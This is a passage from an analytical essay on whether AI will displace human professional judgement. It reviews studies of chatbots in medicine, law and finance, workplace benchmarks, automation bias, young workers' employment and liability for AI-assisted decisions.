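One could object that testing people without AI is artificial, even if their unaided performance declines on some tasks. Zhang (2024), in *AI Supremacy is a Myth*, argues that intelligence has long been distributed between brains and "cognitive artifacts", such as counting stones, writing, mathematics and computers. He says the brain has hardly changed for millennia, while the combined system of brain and technology has grown exponentially. He concludes that AI, as the latest artifact, adds to human intelligence and can't surpass it.

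He is right that unaided performance is often the wrong measure. Nobody judges an accountant by her mental arithmetic, and the fall in Norwegian conscripts' calculation scores may have done Norway very little harm. A society's knowledge can also grow faster than its members' abilities. Terziyan and colleagues note that the public database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, grew from 360,000 structures to 214 million. Biologists can use these structures without getting any better at working them out themselves.

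But the growth of the combined system doesn't show that the human part still matters. In the tax practice example, the lawyer's checking raised the chatbot's score from 90% to 98%. If a newer AI gets 97.5% right alone and the pair still gets 98%, the lawyer adds only half a point. With an even better AI, she might add nothing or introduce mistakes. Under Zhang's definition, the result would still count as augmented human intelligence, so the definition can't be used to judge whether people are keeping pace.

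The human contribution is also less reliable than Zhang's picture of synergy suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of experiments, which Terziyan and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person helped in some kinds of task and hurt in others, so treating a "person with tools" as a unit is useful only if someone measures what the person adds. That contribution depends on unaided skill, which offloading may weaken. A lawyer who no longer knows the tax code, for example, can't correct the AI's mistakes about it.

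### Could people become more capable?

Education is the best-supported way to raise people's unaided ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis of data on more than 600,000 people estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Wealthy countries have already made much of this gain by keeping most young people in school until 18 or later, although the recent PISA results show plenty of room to improve what students learn.

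Drugs and devices have offered less so far. Stimulants such as modafinil have small effects, if any, on the reasoning of healthy people who have slept well. Brain implants have allowed some paralysed people to move a cursor or produce speech, but this restores lost abilities and doesn't improve reasoning.

Genetic selection would be slow even if it worked well and societies accepted it. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos by their genetic scores would raise expected IQ by about 2.5 points, less than one decade's gain from the Flynn effect. Better genetic data could increase that figure, but a child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would be only about 22 in 2050, and nearly everyone working then would have been born without such selection.

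## From passing exams to exercising professional judgement

Step 5 of the argument, that AI will displace human judgement, is about what happens in clinics, law offices and banks. Professional judgement means deciding what to do in a particular case with incomplete information, and answering for the decision. Debates about whether AI can take it over often run four claims together:

1. AI answers exam questions correctly.
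2. AI does professional tasks, such as drafting a letter to a court or listing the possible causes of a fever, to a professional standard.
3. AI decides real cases better than a professional does.
4. AI replaces the professional.

Even an AI that decides better than a professional may not replace her, because cost and legal requirements also affect who gets the work.

### What a licence certifies

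A licensing exam tests minimum competence, and most professions require more than passing it. American doctors spend at least three years treating patients under supervision before they can qualify in a specialty. The CFA Institute requires 4,000 hours of relevant work before it grants its charter. Lawyers in most US states are an exception because they can take clients alone as soon as they are admitted, though nearly all have spent three years at law school.

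In medicine, exam scores predict how well people practise. Gray and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors, who cared for older patients during about 455,000 hospital stays. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within a week than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors during training didn't predict deaths.

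The evidence for law is weaker. In *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (2023), Scott, Goggin and colleagues asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate new lawyers in Nevada, and found little relationship between the ratings and the lawyers' bar exam scores. Everyone in the study had passed, so the results can't show how people who failed would have performed as lawyers.

All the doctors Gray and colleagues studied had already examined patients for years. Their exam scores helped to distinguish between people with that experience, but this is little evidence of how someone with the same knowledge and no experience of patients would do. A chatbot that passes the exam is closer to that inexperienced person.

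### Patients who consult a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether medical knowledge in a chatbot reaches the people who use it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

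Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that they named one roughly 45% of the time.

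| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In about 31% of cases the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the user, compared with about 5% when it was given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. More cases went wrong after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because users didn't include it in their final answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were relevant, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to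 lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also checked whether exam questions could have predicted these results, using 236 questions on the same conditions from a standard medical licensing set. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Tests in which another LLM replaced the participants and played the patient didn't predict the results either.

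The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also paid a small amount to imagine symptoms, and someone actually in pain might describe it more fully or read the answer more carefully. But the study still shows that written exams leave out part of a doctor's job. An exam question already contains the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to get them from a patient who doesn't know which facts are relevant.

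### Doctors with AI and against it

Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to physicians' diagnostic scores in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, even though doctors should be able to use a chatbot's advice better than patients can. In the trial, now mainly of historical interest, 50 physicians worked through cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access did help in a later experiment on treatment decisions, in which physicians scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it.

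*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for claim 3. The paper compares o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with results from hundreds of clinicians. The model scored 89% on the five treatment cases, more than twice the score of either group of physicians. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

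They also used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians each suggested diagnoses from the health records available at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing who had made them, and could rarely even guess. The table shows how often the suggestions included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it, with the number of patients in brackets.

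| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Seen by emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, which is when doctors know least and have to act quickly. By admission, the model and the better physician differed by two patients. Nobody had cleaned up the records, so the result counts against the idea that AI does well only on tidy exam questions.

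*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, called these abilities superhuman. The published title and abstract drop the word, and the evidence fits the milder wording better. Two physicians can't represent the profession. Everyone worked from text, which put the physicians at a disadvantage because at work they can see how ill a patient looks. The researchers add that emergency doctors mostly decide what to do next and where to send the patient, and that the correct diagnosis is only part of those decisions. In a separate set of teaching cases, the model was no better than physicians at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

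Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI also tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. A score for diagnosis alone doesn't penalise this. An outside critic quoted by Medical Brief wanted to know which patients the model got wrong, and whether it did worse with elderly patients or those who don't speak English.

### Trials in live care

Whether AI improves medical decisions depends on what happens to patients. Evidence from live care was still scarce in August 2026 (Basu, 2026), but several trials now exist.

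The largest trial of an LLM took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training, do much of the work of doctors there. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers to use the clinics' record system with or without an LLM that read their notes during the consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

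Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the other patients. The two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that AI helped patients, though a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The researchers found no sign of harm, and the LLM cost about four cents per patient.

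A difference this small is hard to detect. The usual rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average failure rate and d is the difference to be detected. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.75%, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives a similar total of more than 100,000 in ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice*, and points out that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does.

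AI did improve the clinical officers' notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But a study in Nigeria gives a reason not to rely on notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft a plan for each patient, then revise it if they wished after reading an LLM's feedback. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. The LLM's advice removed some unneeded malaria tests but added others that found nothing.

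An LLM is good at making a plan consistent with the written notes. If the health worker has missed a symptom, the plan can look better without being any better for the patient. Brodeur and colleagues' comparison can't rule out this problem either, since both the model and the physicians worked from records that other clinicians had written.

Live trials have also produced clear benefits, mostly where the AI had a narrow job. In a 2026 trial by Tao and colleagues, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and prepared a report, which shortened consultations by about 29%. The trial included 2,069 patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system that reads mammograms (not an LLM) decided whether one or two radiologists should look at each image, instead of the usual two. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported half, with 44% fewer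 readings. The AI took over part of the radiologists' work, but a radiologist still looked at every image.

### Law and finance

There is less evidence from real clients in law, but there are controlled experiments. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. Each student did some tasks with o1-preview, some with the legal research tool Vincent AI and some without AI, assigned at random. Both tools improved the work on most tasks, and where AI helped, students produced about 34% to 140% more per minute. Students cited more nonexistent cases with o1-preview than without AI, but hardly any more with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database.

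This is good evidence that AI helps with legal tasks, at least for beginners. Experienced lawyers might gain less because they already know what a good letter looks like, or more because they would notice the AI's mistakes. The students also did not work with clients, who might leave out awkward facts.

In April 2025 the Australian law firm Allens had 23 senior lawyers mark chatbots' answers to questions about Australian law. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1 all beat the best score of the previous year, but every model's answers varied in quality from one question to the next. Allens also found that the tools often need detailed prompting to identify the right legal context and have trouble expressing uncertainty. As a law firm, Allens has an interest in finding such weaknesses, although it also praised many of the answers.

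In finance, journalists have contrasted chatbots' success in the CFA exams with a test of estate planning, the work of arranging who inherits someone's property. EncorEstate Plans, a firm that sells estate-planning software, put 46 common client questions to the free versions of four chatbots in 2025. PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* gives the results:

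| Chatbot | Questions not answered | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | not reported | 69% A or B, 4% F |
| Perplexity | not reported | 63% A or B, 7% F |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 48% D or F |
| Google AI Mode | 27 | 61% D or F |

These results look much worse than those in The Daily Upside's *AI Bots Passed the CFA Level III Exam*, where the best models scored 75% to 79% on a mock exam. But an F could mean a missing answer. Google AI Mode got a D or F on about 28 of the 46 questions, and it probably didn't answer 27 of those. ChatGPT got a D or F on about 22, and it probably didn't answer 17 of those. If so, Google AI Mode got a low grade on only one of the 19 questions it answered, and ChatGPT on five of 29.

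The chatbots did best on general questions, such as what makes a good trustee, and worse on questions that depend on a particular state's law or the client's existing documents. When asked whether a trust legally has to be notarised, one chatbot got an A, one a D and two an F. This fits the findings from medicine, where missing facts about a case caused much of the difficulty.

The test is weak evidence of how AI compares with professionals, though. According to EncorEstate Plans' *Are ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, and Google AI Mode Accurate and Effective*, the firm's own support team graded the answers. No estate planner answered the same questions, and the free chatbots weren't the models that had done best on the CFA exam. A fair test would give the same models and practising advisers both exam questions and client questions, and graders would mark the answers without knowing who wrote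 them.

### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Two benchmarks cover a wider range of work. One, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compare the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which is which.

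When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47% of tasks, according to CoinGeek. GPT-5 scored 38.8%. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A June 2026 leaderboard by Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890 points, but those points compare models with one another and don't measure how often they beat a professional.

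The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of human work, which averages about 25 hours per project. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to that of the professional who did the job.

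The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score had risen more than sixfold in nine months, but the best AI still failed about five in six projects. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different results in the autumn of 2025, although they tested models of about the same generation. GDPval tasks are shorter and mostly end in a document, which suits an LLM. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often involve large design files, and a single unusable file can spoil the whole job. Few of these projects resemble the work of a doctor or a lawyer, so a low score on the index isn't evidence that those professions are safe.

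Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't imply that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end. Someone has already decided what the client needs, gathered the files and written the instructions, and in many professions those steps take much of the judgement.

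AI seems to be improving broadly across ordinary work tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of AI suddenly mastering one group of tasks without improving on the rest. If that continues, AI is more likely to take over a growing share of each professional's job than to eliminate a few jobs all at once.

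### When a person checks the machine

If AI does the tasks and a professional approves the results, the arrangement depends on how well the professional checks them. People are worse at this than they expect because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they said came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and about 45% correctly. The radiologists didn't also read the images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show exactly how many mistakes the false advice caused, but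 a drop of nearly 40 points among the most experienced is hard to explain without it.

People can trust the machine too little as well as too much. In the Kenyan trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious warning. The panel considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them, but the clinical officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. The panel judged the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 72% of the cases.

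A simple formula shows when checking helps. If the AI is right with probability a, the person catches a share c of its mistakes, and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers, then the accuracy of the pair is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's answers corrects half the mistakes and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct answers. The review would raise accuracy from 90% to 93.2% with a weaker AI, but lower it from 99% to 97.5% with a stronger one. This reviewer improves accuracy only if the AI alone is right less than about 96% of the time.

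Experiments are consistent with this. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone, by 0.64. Relative to the better of the two, combining them tended to produce gains when people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed people. The losses came mostly from tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

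Most of those experiments gave people little training with the AI and no reliable way to tell when it was likely to be wrong. A workplace can do better, for example by having the AI handle the cases it is good at and sending the others to a person, as in the Swedish mammography trial. Vaccaro and colleagues' average therefore measures the result of simply pairing a person with an AI, not the limit of what a well-designed team could achieve.

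### Is AI displacing professionals yet?

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records of millions of Americans to compare jobs more exposed to AI, such as software development, with less exposed ones, such as nursing care. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19% but also reports that displacement is not widespread.

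A relative gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in less exposed jobs and fell by 11% in exposed ones, the gap would be 19%. Firms could cause that fall just by hiring fewer graduates.

AI is a plausible cause, because beginners do many of the well-specified tasks that LLMs do best, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. But the timing allows other explanations:

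- Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology firms were ending a hiring boom that had begun in the pandemic. Firms often stop hiring beginners first. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which removes troubles that affect all of a firm's staff, but not those that hit junior programmers in particular.
- From 2022, American tax law made firms spread the cost of software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. Congress reversed this in 2025, so a continued decline afterwards would count against it.
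- Firms may have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not it could.

Recent graduates' unemployment rate had already risen above the rate for all workers before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the New York Federal Reserve. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024, and could rule out average effects of more than about 1%. That was early, and Danish firms may behave differently from American ones, but the study shows that people can use AI widely at work without losing pay or hours.

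Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also only about 1% of the total. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 in the first half of 2026, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Some firms may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, and others may not mention AI when it played a part.

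None of this evidence is mainly about licensed professions. The best-known forecast about one of them, radiology, was wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the report, and demand for scans grew.

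Whether this continues depends partly on a race that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 464*, between the expansion of AI's capabilities and that of people's comparative advantage. Comparative advantage means that people can keep work that AI does better, as long as AI is more valuable elsewhere. A law firm with a limited amount of AI might use it all on difficult contracts and leave simpler ones to junior lawyers. The argument weakens as AI becomes cheap and plentiful, because the firm could then use it for both.

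### Who answers for the decision

Many people expect liability and trust to keep professionals in charge even if AI outperforms them. Unlike an AI, a lawyer has a licence that a regulator can take away. Her clients can also sue her, and she can explain to a court why she acted as she did. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Blaming the chatbot didn't spare them the fine, and the case gave other lawyers a reason to check a chatbot's citations.

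Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, instead bases the case for human judgement on the limits of the technology. He argues that LLMs predict from patterns in past text, so they fail when something new happens, and that this will probably preserve an essential role for people. AI's success on unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics problems has since weakened that argument. The argument from liability is stronger because it doesn't depend on any weakness of AI, though laws and insurance policies can change.

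In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the company took out malpractice insurance for the AI. Renewing a prescription is among the easier decisions in medicine, but the pilot shows that a company and an insurer can carry the liability without a doctor signing off on each decision. Liability may also push doctors toward AI. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) quotes the head of a medical AI company who thinks that not asking a frontier model for a second opinion borders on "malpractice". He has a commercial interest in this view, but if courts came to agree, a doctor who overruled the AI and was wrong would be harder to defend than one who followed it.

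A person can also stay in charge in name only. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine tests. The system did not use an LLM. Each decision carried a doctor's name, but nobody can weigh a medical case in 1.2 seconds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they have little control over.

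Firms have a financial incentive to cut back on human review. If a lawyer needs an hour to check a contract that an AI drafts in a minute, a firm that lets her spend five minutes can charge much less, and its clients may not notice the difference for years. As the AI improves, she finds fewer mistakes and the hour becomes harder to justify. She may also lose the skill to find them. AI would then have replaced her judgement, but employment figures would not show it because she would still be signing off on the contracts.

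An organisation can test whether its oversight of AI works. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice them, and a hospital or law firm could similarly insert known errors into AI drafts. The share that reviewers catch is the c in the formula above, and a sample of cases where they overruled the AI would give an estimate of f.
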